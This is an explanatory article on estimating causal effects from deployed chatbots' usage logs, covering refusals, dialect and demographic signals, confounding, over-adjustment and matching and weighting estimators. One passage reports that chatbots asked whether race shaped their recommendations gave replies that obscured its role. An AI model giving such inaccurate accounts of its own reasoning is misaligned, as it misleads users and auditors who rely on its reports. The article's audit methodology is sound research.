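# Observational causal inference for auditing deployed AI systems from usage logs

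## What usage logs record and what an audit asks of them

Observational causal inference means estimating cause and effect from data that did not come from an experiment. Epidemiologists and economists developed much of it because they often cannot assign people to smoke or to lose a job. People who audit artificial intelligence (AI) systems often cannot run experiments either. The system is already in service, and the auditor wants to know whether it treats some people differently from others, or whether its answers change what people do next. The auditor works from usage logs, which record real interactions with a deployed system, including the inputs, the outputs and often the times, settings and user identifiers. Chatbots, video recommenders and the moderation systems that remove posts all produce such logs.

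### The fields of a log

A chat log is essentially a long table. Suppose that someone in England asks a chatbot one evening how much paracetamol is safe alongside a cold remedy. The chatbot declines and suggests a pharmacist, and the person rewords the question and tries again. A fairly complete log would hold something like this:

| Field | Entry in the invented record | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
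| Conversation identifier | c-20417 | Keeping the messages of one conversation together |
| Time | 14 March 2024, 21:42 | Comparing periods before and after a change to the system |
| Model version | A dated release of GPT-4 | Keeping different models apart |
| Temperature | 1.0 | Knowing how much chance entered into the choice of words |
| User identifier | A scrambled code ("hash") of the internet address | Linking conversations that probably came from one person |
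| Location | England | Comparing places |
| Input | The question about paracetamol | Knowing what the system was responding to |
| Moderation score | 0.02 | A classifier's rating of how risky the input is |
| Output | A refusal, with advice to ask a pharmacist | The system's behavior |
| Next input | The same question, reworded | The user's behavior |

Usage logs have no field for much of what an auditor needs. The raw record doesn't mark an output as a refusal, for example, so someone has to add that label. In *RAW*, a study of how users react when chatbots refuse them, Kireyev (2026) had a language model do this for about $0.30 per thousand conversations. A second model agreed with the first on 89% of the responses that both labeled. That is good enough for many purposes, but it leaves 11% of those responses in dispute. Silence is harder to interpret, because a user who sends nothing more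 may be satisfied or may have given up. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a language model assess 100,000 logged conversations. The model found some kind of failure in 62,557 of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong.

### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Companies rarely publish their logs, so most outside studies of chatbots rely on two public ones.

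WildChat is a dataset of chatbot conversations collected by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. Ai2 put two free chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a public hosting site for AI demonstrations. One used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other used GPT-4. Users needed no account but had to agree to let Ai2 collect their chats. The original release holds about 1.04 million conversations from April 2023 to the end of April 2024. A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, continues to the end of July 2025 and includes conversations with later OpenAI models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini.

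*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is older than WildChat and covers more models. The researchers gathered its one million conversations from about 210,000 IP addresses between April and August 2023, on their own free website. Visitors could talk to one of 25 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, or compare two side by side. Almost half of the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, largely because it was the site's default. Unlike WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M has no timestamps or hashed IP addresses.

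None of these models is current. Potts and Sudhof knew of no comparable public log for the frontier models of 2026, and when they had newer models answer a sample of WildChat's old prompts, failure rates were considerably lower. A failure rate measured on GPT-4's answers from 2023 therefore describes GPT-4 in 2023. Researchers still use the logs, partly because they have nothing better and partly because they want to study the users. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, for instance, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) classified 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat by purpose and topic.

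The users are also unusual. Ai2 warns that its hosting site mainly attracts developers and others connected to the IT sector, and that anonymity may encourage conversations people would avoid on a service that requires registration. Zheng and colleagues describe most of their visitors as hobbyists and researchers trying out new models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, a 2026 analysis of hostility in LMSYS-Chat-1M, treats the conversations as evaluation sessions in which people probe and compare models.

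Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, measured the difference using the private logs of Bing Copilot, a mass-market chatbot from Microsoft, where Tomlinson works. Over their six-month study period in 2024, simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of the tasks people brought to Copilot. In WildChat the share fell from 32% to 17% over the period they examined. They also found that a large part of WildChat consists of prompts sent in bulk from identical templates, for jobs such as translation, rather than ordinary conversation. Nor does a hashed address reliably identify one person. Hicke and Tomlinson discarded 3,099 addresses, with 677,000 conversations between them, because they looked like shared networks. An estimate can therefore be sound for the people in WildChat but wrong for the customers of a bank's chatbot.

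### The effect on the output and the effect on the user

An auditor can use a log to study two different causal questions. One is how the system's response, as the outcome, changes when an attribute of the user or the context changes. The other treats the response as the cause and examines how changing it affects the user's later behavior.

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, sorted about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1 and two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, by what the user disclosed and how the chatbot replied. They also had questionnaire scores for the users. GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions of people who scored high on depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Replika gave more advice to people with a strong attachment to it. Chu and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, which seems right. People with high scores probably write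 different messages, and the chatbot may have replied to those messages as it would have if anyone else had sent them.

Kireyev studies whether a refusal makes a user less likely to send another message. What causes the model to refuse matters to the study only insofar as it makes this effect harder to estimate.

Whether a system treats users differently is easy to confuse with whether it changes what they do, but answering one question settles little about the other. A chatbot might give shorter answers to people who write in a dialect without affecting what they do, or it might treat everyone exactly alike and cause them all to stop using it.

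### Potential outcomes

Statisticians state both questions in terms of potential outcomes. For the refusal in the invented record, let T be 1 if the chatbot refuses and 0 if it answers, and let Y be 1 if the user sends another message and 0 if not. Every conversation has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is what the user would do after a refusal, and Y(0) is what the same user would do at the same moment after an answer. The effect of the refusal in that conversation is Y(1) − Y(0).

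The chatbot refused the person asking about paracetamol, and the person wrote again, so Y(1) is 1. Y(0) is what would have happened without the refusal, so no log can record it, however large.

Averages are more tractable, but there is more than one average to choose from. The exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate is its estimand. Two are common, with E standing for the average over conversations:

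- the average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], over all conversations;
- the average effect on the treated, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1], over only those conversations in which the chatbot actually refused.

A company that is thinking of refusing far more widely would want the average effect. One that wants to know what its present refusals cost would want the effect on the treated, which is Kireyev's estimand. The two can differ a good deal, as an invented log of 1,000 conversations makes plain:

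| Prompts | Conversations | Refusals | Users who continue after an answer | Users who continue after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 80 | 60% | 40% |
| Risky | 200 | 120 | 30% | 20% |

A refusal lowers the chance of another message by 20 percentage points for ordinary prompts and by 10 for risky ones. The average effect over all conversations is −18 points. The average effect on the treated, meaning the conversations with a refusal, is −14 points because most refusals are responses to risky prompts.

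Now suppose that an analyst does not know which prompts were risky and simply compares the groups. After an answer, 456 of 800 users continue, or 57%. After a refusal, 56 of 200 do, or 28%. The raw gap is −29 points, about twice the effect on the treated. Adding and subtracting one term accounts for the excess:

E[Y | T = 1] − E[Y | T = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1] + { E[Y(0) | T = 1] − E[Y(0) | T = 0] }

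The left side is the raw gap. The first term on the right is the effect on the treated, −14 percentage points. The term in braces is the baseline difference between the two groups. If the chatbot had answered everybody, 42% of the users it refused would have continued, compared with 57% of the others, a difference of −15 points.

Random assignment removes the part in braces. If a coin toss decides each refusal, the refused and answered groups contain the same mix of ordinary and risky prompts, apart from luck, and the same mix of everything else, including things nobody recorded. In the example, 36% of users would continue after a refusal and 54% after an answer. The difference of −18 points is exactly the average effect, and the analyst can find it without a theory of why people stop chatting. It is also the effect on the treated in this case, because the coin picks a fair sample of all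 conversations.

When refusals are not assigned by coin flip, a prompt's riskiness is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so distorts the comparison. Risky prompts are more likely to be refused, and they also tend to come from people who would have left early anyway. A simple comparison of refused and answered prompts therefore wrongly attributes some of those early departures to the refusal.

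Confounding can be this severe in real data. In Kireyev's analysis of risky prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, users of the model Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal. After he adjusted for the content and riskiness of the prompts, the gap was 3 points, and he could not distinguish it from zero. If the adjustment is right, differences in the prompts account for about 18 of the 21 points.

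### Why auditors turn to logs

An auditor who can run a randomized experiment should normally run one, because random assignment saves so much trouble. Companies routinely run such experiments, called A/B tests, by showing different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. Most auditors cannot do this. An outsider cannot choose which of a company's users get refusals. A business that has built its product on another company's model often can't either, because it receives the model through a fixed interface with no setting for refusals. As Kireyev points out, switching to another supplier changes the model's ability, style, speed and price all at once.

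Some experiments would also be wrong to run. To randomize refusals, an operator would have to deliberately let the model comply with some of the dangerous requests that the operator's policy requires it to refuse, which are the requests auditors most want to know about.

Nobody can now run a randomized experiment on how the first version of GPT-4 affected its users in March 2023, but logs from that time still record what happened. The problem predates chatbots. In *Auditing Algorithms*, an overview of the field, Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) describe the dynamic and ephemeral nature of the content as a considerable challenge in studying what platforms show people.

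The last reason is that tests may not resemble use. Take *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection for suicide thoughts?* (2026), which covers 17 chatbots and 2,550 conversations. All of them followed one protocol: a disclosure at one of three levels of severity, then a scripted refusal each time the chatbot recommended outside help, then a change of topic. The uniformity makes the chatbots comparable, and no log could offer it. But people in distress do not follow a protocol, and they may come back for weeks. Chu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 asked distressed users progressively fewer follow-up questions over four weeks of conversations, a drift that a single scripted session would miss. (Their GPT-4.1 data came from 110 recruited participants, so this too was a study with some control over the setting, if not over what people wrote.)

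### Where log studies fit among audits

The word "audit" has a particular history here. In the 1970s the research unit of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development began to use audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a well-known later version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under randomly assigned names, such as Emily or Lakisha, and count the replies. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed carrying the idea over to internet platforms and set out five designs:

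- In a code audit, researchers inspect the algorithm itself.
- In a noninvasive user audit, they collect information about users' normal interactions with the platform, by survey or by having users share their queries and results.
- In a scraping audit, they send the platform repeated automated requests.
- In a sock puppet audit, computer programs pose as users.
- In a crowdsourced or collaborative audit, hired people or volunteers act as the testers.

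A log study most closely resembles the noninvasive user audit in Sandvig and colleagues' taxonomy, because it observes what ordinary users did without disturbing the platform. It also avoids their main worry about surveys, that people misremember and misreport what they do online. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) fits the category closely. Its participants, in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, exported their complete chat histories and shared them along with their age and gender. The taxonomy has no category for companies that analyze their own logs, as Microsoft did with Copilot's. Sandvig and colleagues left out any design that depended on asking the platform, since they expected a platform with something to hide to keep quiet.

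They warned that because this design has no manipulation or random assignment, a finding that disadvantaged users get worse search results might have a variety of causes. Twelve years later, some researchers who work with logs remain just as careful. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 WildChat users over time and found that those who varied their phrasing more in their first sessions went on using the chatbot for longer. The researchers add that current data cannot assess causal claims. Curiosity, for example, may lead people both to vary their phrasing and to keep using the chatbot.

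Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, are more hopeful. They agree that logged data are often confounded and that deployment conditions keep shifting, but they see this as a reason to use causal methods, which statisticians designed for such data. Their disagreement with Zhu is narrower than it sounds. The habits of Zhu's users came from the users themselves, so the log provides no way to separate the habit from the person. Refusals are sometimes different, because the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. Whether a log can support a causal claim depends on whether it contains such variation, where the cause differed for reasons unrelated to what the user would have done anyway.

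## What it means for a user attribute to affect a system's response

Suppose an auditor finds that a chatbot refuses people who write in African American English more often than people who write in Standard American English. The auditor would like to say that the users' race, or at least their dialect, changed how the system responded. The meaning of this causal claim is less obvious than it looks, because a user's race doesn't vary from one conversation to the next as refusals can.

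### How an attribute reaches the model

A language model computes its response from the text and settings it receives, so a user's race, sex or age can affect the response only if those inputs carry information about it. The prompt is the most obvious place for such an attribute signal. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil et al., 2024) gives the example of a user who asks what color a football is. The spelling "color" suggests an American, for whom the answer is brown, while "colour" suggests a British user, for whom it is black and white.

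Signals can also come from outside the prompt. Some chatbots keep a memory of earlier conversations and add parts of it to the input, which may also include metadata such as a location or language setting. Routing, the platform's choice of which model handles a request, can affect the response without the attribute reaching the model. If a platform sends free accounts to a weaker model, and members of one group are more likely to have free accounts, that group gets worse answers on average, even though the model received no information about the group.

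Different signals of the same attribute can have very different effects. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent seven chatbots about 120,000 invented requests for university and neighborhood recommendations. When a request included a statement like "keep in mind, I am Black", the chatbots recommended neighborhoods with considerably more Black residents. Mentioning something stereotypically associated with a racial group had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had at most a minimal effect.

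In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two small open models 2,219 sentence openings to complete, sometimes stating the user's identity and sometimes rewording the instruction in a dialect. Stating that the user was Black increased refusals, whereas using African American English reduced the chance of a refusal to nearly zero. The researchers wrote the dialect instructions themselves, so real speakers might get different results. Still, the effect of being Black on refusals has no single value for these models, because it depends on whether race is stated or suggested by dialect.

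An auditor has to distinguish the user's actual attribute from the signal the user sends, and both from what the system infers. A Londoner who writes "color" out of habit is British but sends an American signal, and the system's inference may match neither. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) asked 18 models to guess the demographics of people behind neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. The models that guessed usually chose white, urban and well educated. Because the prompts explicitly asked for a guess, the high rates don't establish that a model makes one while answering an ordinary question.

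### What a complete log rules out

A study of whether refusals drive users away has to worry about traits that no log records, such as patience. A study of the output does not, provided that the log holds every input. Let X be everything that reached the model and Y its response. The model computes Y from X and from some random draws that settle the choice of words, and those draws have nothing to do with the user. So for any trait U of the user,

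P(Y | X, U) = P(Y | X)

Wealth or race may well influence X. Once X is fixed, they cannot influence Y, so no hidden trait can confound the comparison.

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, consider a prosecutor who decides whether to charge people the police have arrested and who knows only what is in the police reports. A researcher with the same reports can compare cases that match in everything except the stated race. Even if the police discriminated in choosing whom to arrest, the researcher can still study the prosecutor's decisions, because the arrests came before the prosecutor learned anyone's race. The estimate covers only arrested people. Similarly, an auditor can study how a model treats the prompts that got past a biased filter, but the estimate does not cover the prompts the filter blocked.

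Under this equation, the system treats two identical inputs the same way whoever sent them, so an auditor who holds the whole input fixed will always find an effect of zero. To detect a nonzero effect, the auditor must separate the part of the input that signals the attribute from the rest, and compare inputs that differ only in that signal. This is easy when the signal is a separate line such as "I am Black", but harder when it is dialect, which runs through the whole prompt. People who write in different dialects may also ask about different things. The auditor can try to hold the meaning fixed instead of the words, but this requires a measure of meaning that may itself be affected by dialect.

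Comparable inputs may also be missing. If only one group asks about a certain medicine, there is no overlap, so matching cannot find counterparts in the other group. Gaebler and colleagues advise restricting the analysis to cases that have counterparts, then checking how much unmeasured confounding could change the result.

All this assumes a complete log. Gaebler and colleagues' prosecutor might have read witness statements that the researcher never received. If such statements were more common in white people's cases, the comparison would mislead. Chatbots have several equivalents:

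- A log of visible messages may omit the memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of memory in ChatGPT, explains that memories form when users ask for them and also when the system picks out details by itself. Two people may send the same question about paracetamol while the model receives a stored note that one of them drinks heavily. If such notes are more common in one group, an auditor who cannot see them may blame the group's dialect for the extra refusals.
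- The log may not record routing, so that answers from two models look like answers from one.
- The log may omit documents that the system retrieved before it answered, such as search results for the user's city.

In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) point out that updates, memory and shared retrieval can make one person's conversation depend on earlier conversations with other people. Two identical messages sent a week apart may then belong to quite different inputs.

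An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and treat a group label as the signal that changed the answer. If an operator infers a user's location from their IP address only after the conversation, that inferred location could not have changed the answer, though it can still be used to label the user's group.

### Whether race or sex can be a cause

The two potential outcomes of a refusal are easy to imagine, because the chatbot could have answered the same prompt. It is much harder to say what it would mean for the same person to send the same message but be of another race. Many statisticians hold that there is "no causation without manipulation", and on that view race may not be a cause.

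Greiner and Rubin (2011) propose a solution to this problem in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*. They replace the race a person has with the race a decision-maker perceives, which could differ while the person stays the same. *Causation and Manipulation, V*, a post on a Harvard blog, adds that this requires a specific actor, such as a jury or a firm, and a moment when that actor first perceives the trait; "the public" is too vague. A chatbot suits this approach rather well, since it is a single system and a complete log shows when it first received the signal.

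A model's perception of the user is harder to access. In 2024, Jin and colleagues judged that existing methods could not find this perception and change it directly. They proposed rewriting the prompt in another group's style while keeping its meaning, then comparing the answers.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, argues that good experiments on discrimination already vary the signal of race. Researchers who put different names on identical résumés do not change any applicant's race. Their test works because, outside the experiment, employers can usually tell something about race from a name. The best-known version left out Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African American names, because survey respondents didn't recognize them as such. Weinberger compares this to relabeling a painting to see what buyers then offer,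 which is possible even though nobody can turn a forgery into an original.

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) raises a deeper objection, using the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments because women more often applied to the competitive ones. Causal analysts draw this as two paths from sex to admission, one direct and one through a mediator, the choice of department. The total effect includes both paths, while a direct effect excludes the one through department choice, as if everyone had to apply to mathematics and only the sex on the form changed.

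Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex can be separated from its supposed effects in this way. They say that belief in the resurrection is part of what makes someone Catholic, rather than an effect of being Catholic. Likewise, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society. If we hold such parts of sex fixed, it is unclear what is left to have a direct effect.

Varying the signal answers part of this objection, because an auditor can report that refusals rose when a prompt changed from one dialect to another without having a theory of race. The auditor does need a theory to call the result racial discrimination, or to decide which other features of the prompt to hold fixed. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a collection of elements and study them separately, though someone must still decide which elements count as part of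 race. Their approach fits Haq and Saldías's finding that two signals of race had opposite effects.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) say they don't consider empirical tests of discrimination impossible. They argue that every such test relies on accounts of what race is and what fair treatment is, and that researchers rarely defend either. The numbers below support this argument.

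### A refusal table with two explanations

Suppose that groups A and B write in different dialects and that the log contains 1,000 conversations from each. A classifier inside the system scores the risk of every prompt. The system then refuses 2% of low-risk prompts and 20% of high-risk prompts, whichever group they come from.

| Risk score | Group A: prompts | Group A: refusals | Group B: prompts | Group B: refusals |
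|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 16 | 400 | 8 |
| High | 200 | 40 | 600 | 120 |
| All | 1,000 | 56 (5.6%) | 1,000 | 128 (12.8%) |

The raw gap is 7.2 percentage points. An auditor who compares only prompts with the same risk score finds no gap at all.

If group B really makes riskier requests, the correct estimate of the dialect's effect on refusals is zero. Risk is then a confounder, because it is correlated with B's dialect and leads to refusals, but the dialect does not cause it. If the same people had made the same requests in A's dialect, the system would have refused just as many.

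Suppose instead that both groups make the same requests, 800 harmless and 200 risky, but the classifier misreads B's dialect and gives a high risk score to 400 of B's harmless prompts. The system refuses 80 of these when it would otherwise have refused 8, and the 72 extra refusals are the entire gap of 7.2 points. The risk score is now a mediator, because the dialect raises the score and a higher score makes refusal more likely. An auditor who adjusts for the score removes the effect the audit was meant to find, a mistake called over-adjustment.

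In symbols, let M(z) be the score that a prompt gets when its writer uses dialect z, and let Y(z, m) be 1 if the system refuses a prompt with dialect z and score m. For the requests that B's users made, the two effects are:

- total effect: E[Y(b, M(b)) − Y(a, M(a))]
- direct effect at a fixed score m: E[Y(b, m) − Y(a, m)]

The direct effect is zero under both explanations. The total effect is zero if the dialect doesn't affect the scores, and 7.2 points if the misreading accounts for all the difference in scores. It is 3.6 points if the classifier misread only 200 harmless prompts and B's users really made 200 extra risky requests. All three cases produce the same table, so further analysis of the table can't distinguish them. The auditor needs evidence about the classifier, for instance from rewriting some of B's prompts in A's dialect and scoring them again.

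This kind of misreading does happen. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used a language model to translate image-generation prompts into five English dialects, then tested several safety filters on the results. One filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in Standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but it flagged fewer in Jamaican English than in the standard dialect. OpenAI's moderation tool was instead more lenient toward African American English, catching about three percentage points fewer harmful prompts than the 30% it caught in the standard dialect. An auditor who adjusted for that tool's scores could miss undue leniency rather than undue severity, so the direction of the error is hard to guess in advance.

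Using a separate classifier afterward might not help. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on moderation, traces part of the problem to the human judgments used to train classifiers. In one study it covers, annotators were less likely to label a tweet offensive once they knew its probable dialect. An auditor's classifier trained on similar labels may misread the same prompts that the system's classifier does, and adjusting for its scores would then hide the disparity just as much.

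The effect to report also depends on whose conduct is being audited. If one company supplies the risk scores and another supplies the model that answers, the score is part of the model's input. An effect of zero is then a fair finding for the model, even if 7.2 points is the right finding for the whole service. In a 2007 blog post, *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner gives the general rule that adjusting for earlier differences makes sense only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker for them. The law usually excuses an employer for differences in applicants' schooling. It may be less likely to excuse a university for spending less on women's sports because its female students show less interest, since earlier stereotyping probably shaped that interest.

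Greiner's rule matters even when the classifier is accurate. Perhaps B's users ask more dangerous medical questions because they can't afford a doctor. The system did not cause this difference, and most auditors would probably adjust for it. A public health service auditing its own chatbot might reasonably choose not to.

### Wanted personalization and unwanted disparity

It isn't always a fault when a user attribute affects the output. Jin and colleagues use the football question as a case where users benefit from the system's inference. They contrast it with giving students different help based on their social background, which they regard as wrong. They treat tailoring answers to people who believe misinformation as an intermediate case, which may please the user and harm everyone else. The causal estimate has the same form in all three cases.

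Kantharuban and colleagues consider what the user wanted. Someone who asks for university recommendations and adds "I am Black" may well hope to hear about historically Black universities. Someone who only mentions volunteering with an organization that serves Black communities has not indicated that preference, yet the chatbots tailored their suggestions in both cases. When the researchers asked whether race had influenced the suggestions, the chatbots' replies tended to obscure its role, so asking the system is a poor substitute for estimating the effect.

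A system that doesn't tailor its responses may not serve users equally either. In the same experiments, requests that revealed no race got recommendations much like those for white users. White users therefore lost little by omitting their race, but other users had to disclose theirs to get equally suitable suggestions.

Memory makes it harder to distinguish wanted personalization from unwanted effects, because users may not know what the system has stored. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), researchers placed user profiles in the memories of 15 models and tested their understanding of emotional situations. Performance changed significantly in 11 of the models, nearly always for the worse. The correct answers did not depend on the profile, so these changes are hard to see as wanted personalization. *ConMem* (2026) compares a response produced with a given memory to one produced without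 it, and labels the difference as useful, unnecessary, neutral or risky. A useful change must be relevant and supported by the user's history, while an overgeneralization from that history counts as risky. An average effect across a log cannot supply these labels, because they require a judgment about each response.

Another option is to restrict the system to what users have openly said. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalized chatbots affect people over time, instructed its model to use stated attributes and not to speculate about others. The paper acknowledges that this leaves out the effects of inferred attributes. In an ordinary log, the effects of stated and inferred attributes are mixed together.

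### Why later turns are harder

So far each conversation has consisted of one prompt and one response. In a longer exchange, every input after the first contains the system's earlier outputs and the user's replies to them.

Fresh and Shin set out the possible causal questions about conversations. Their outcomes are effects on the user, such as a change in political attitudes after talking to a rude chatbot. Most of their estimands have a counterpart for the effect on the output, in which the user's signal changes instead of the chatbot's message:

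| Fresh and Shin's estimand | What changes in their version | Counterpart for the effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Opening message | The chatbot's first message | How the first response changes with the signal in the user's first message |
| Message, given the history | One chatbot message after the same exchange | How the next response changes with the signal in the latest user message, after the same exchange |
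| Policy | The rules that generate all the chatbot's messages | Whether the signal has a different effect in two systems |
| Conversation | The entire exchange | How all the responses change if the signal is there from the start |

They also define effects for a feature of the conversation, such as its incivility, and for cumulative exposure to that feature.

The opening-message estimand works best when the chatbot speaks first. In most chatbot logs the user speaks first, so the chatbot's first message is already a reaction to that user, which can confound estimates of the message's effect. This order helps when estimating the effect of a user attribute on the system's output, because the first input contains nothing the system wrote earlier, apart from any memory.

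By the second turn, the conversation history can already reflect the attribute's effect on the system's first response. Suppose groups A and B make the same requests, and the system refuses 5% of A's first messages and 15% of B's. Everyone who gets a refusal rewords the request, and the system refuses 40% of the rewordings. Everyone who gets an answer asks a follow-up question, and the system refuses 5% of those. The second-turn refusal rate is then 6.75% for A and 10.25% for B. This gap of 3.5 points vanishes if the auditor compares only people with the same first-turn outcome, even though unequal treatment on the first turn caused all of it. Adjusting for the history is over-adjustment because the history is a mediator.

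Leaving out the history also fails, because users help create it. Fresh and Shin imagine a therapist and an internet troll who each talk to a chatbot instructed to be uncivil. The therapist calms the conversation and the troll escalates it, so the two exchanges become very different under the same instructions. If B's users happened to be more combative than A's, a raw comparison of later turns would wrongly attribute the effects of their behavior to the system. The history therefore carries both part of the effect and part of the confounding.

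A complete log is enough to answer the narrow question of how the next response depends on the latest message, given everything before it. But after a few turns almost every history is unique, so the auditor can rarely find two that match. Fresh and Shin suggest grouping histories by a summary such as their topic or level of civility, which allows more comparisons but treats different conversations as if they were alike. They also suggest randomizing the chatbot's message at a chosen turn, which requires control of the system. Someone who has only the logs can draw the most reliable conclusions from first turns, but these cannot reveal changes that build up slowly, like the drift that Chu and colleagues found.

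## Matching and adjustment for recorded differences

Suppose group B in the refusal table really makes riskier requests, so risk is a confounder and the auditor should adjust for it. Suppose also that the system now refuses 25% of B's high-risk prompts instead of 20%, and nothing else changes.

| Risk score | Group A: prompts | Group A: refusals | Group B: prompts | Group B: refusals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
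| Low | 800 | 16 (2%) | 400 | 8 (2%) | 0 |
| High | 200 | 40 (20%) | 600 | 150 (25%) | 5 points |
| All | 1,000 | 56 (5.6%) | 1,000 | 158 (15.8%) | 10.2 points |

The raw gap is now 10.2 percentage points. Some of it comes only from B sending more high-risk prompts, and the auditor wants to remove that part. Every method for doing so relies on selection on observables, the assumption that among cases with the same recorded variables, who gets the treatment is unrelated to the outcomes they would have with or without it. The treatment here is B's dialect, so the assumption is that A's and B's prompts with the same score would have the same refusal rate if both groups wrote in the same dialect.

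### Exact matching

The simplest method is to pair each of B's prompts with one of A's that has the same score. B has 400 low-risk prompts and A has 800, so each of B's can have a different match. B has 600 high-risk prompts and A has only 200, so each of A's is used three times. The 1,000 matches from A include 8 refusals at low risk and 120 at high risk, a refusal rate of 12.8%. B's rate is 15.8%, so the adjusted gap is 3.0 percentage points.

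If an auditor uses each of A's prompts only once, 400 of B's high-risk prompts have no match, and the gap among the remaining 600 pairs is 1.7 points. The estimate changes only because it now covers a less risky selection of B's prompts.

The 3.0-point figure is the effect on the treated, because it weights the gaps by B's mix of low-risk and high-risk prompts. Weighting by A's mix gives 1.0 point, and weighting by the mix of all 2,000 prompts gives the average effect, 2.0 points. An auditor who wants to know how many extra refusals B's users are getting should report the 3.0-point figure.

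### Propensity scores and inverse weighting

Exact matching becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, and many of B's prompts would have no exact counterpart. The propensity score reduces the recorded variables to one number, the probability of treatment given those variables. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved in 1983 that if selection on observables holds for the full set of variables, it also holds for this one number, so an auditor can match on it alone.

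For a dialect, the propensity score is the share of similar prompts that come from B. It is 1/3 at low risk (400 of 1,200 prompts) and 3/4 at high risk (600 of 800). A real log has too many kinds of prompt to count this way, so auditors usually train a model to predict which group wrote each prompt.

The auditor can also skip the pairing and weight the prompts instead. With e as the propensity score, the weights are:

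| Risk score | e | Effect on B: weight for A's prompts, e / (1 − e) | Average effect: weight for A's prompts, 1 / (1 − e) | Average effect: weight for B's prompts, 1 / e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| High | 3/4 | 3 | 4 | 1.33 |

For the effect on B, A's 800 low-risk prompts count as 400 and its 200 high-risk prompts count as 600, which matches B's mix. A's weighted refusal rate is 12.8%, so the gap is again 3.0 points. For the average effect, the weights give each group the same risk mix as all 2,000 prompts. The refusal rates are then 11.2% for B and 9.2% for A, a gap of 2.0 points.

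### The doubly robust estimator

Weighting relies on a good model of who belongs to which group. The auditor could instead model the refusals. This means learning from A's prompts how refusal depends on risk, then predicting whether B's prompts would have been refused if they had been written in A's dialect. Augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) uses both models, so that each can make up for errors in the other.

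Let T be 1 for a prompt from B and 0 for one from A, let Y be 1 if the system refuses, and let W stand for the recorded variables. Let g₁(W) and g₀(W) be the predicted refusal rates in B's and A's dialects. With n prompts in all, the estimate of the average effect is

(1/n) Σ { g₁(W) − g₀(W) + T · [Y − g₁(W)] / e(W) − (1 − T) · [Y − g₀(W)] / [1 − e(W)] }

With n₁ prompts from B, the estimate of the effect on the treated is

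(1/n₁) Σ { T · [Y − g₀(W)] − (1 − T) · [e(W) / (1 − e(W))] · [Y − g₀(W)] }

In the second formula, the auditor first compares B's actual refusals with the predictions for the same prompts in A's dialect. The auditor then measures the errors in those predictions for A's own prompts, weights the errors to match B's mix of prompts, and subtracts them from the first difference.

Suppose the refusal model is bad and predicts A's overall rate of 5.6% for every prompt, or the propensity model is bad and gives every prompt a score of 1/2.

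| Refusal model | Propensity model | First step | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 points |
| Bad | Good | 10.2 | 7.2 | 3.0 points |
| Good | Bad | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 points |
| Bad | Bad | 10.2 | 0 | 10.2 points |

Statisticians call the estimate doubly robust because it is right if either model is right. If both models leave out risk, the estimate is just the raw gap. The method protects only against misusing the recorded variables, not against a confounder missing from the log.

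### Text as a confounder

A two-level risk score is a crude summary of a prompt. The content of a request affects whether the system refuses and may differ between groups, so ideally the auditor would adjust for the request itself. Two people rarely type the same words, so exact matching is impossible for most prompts.

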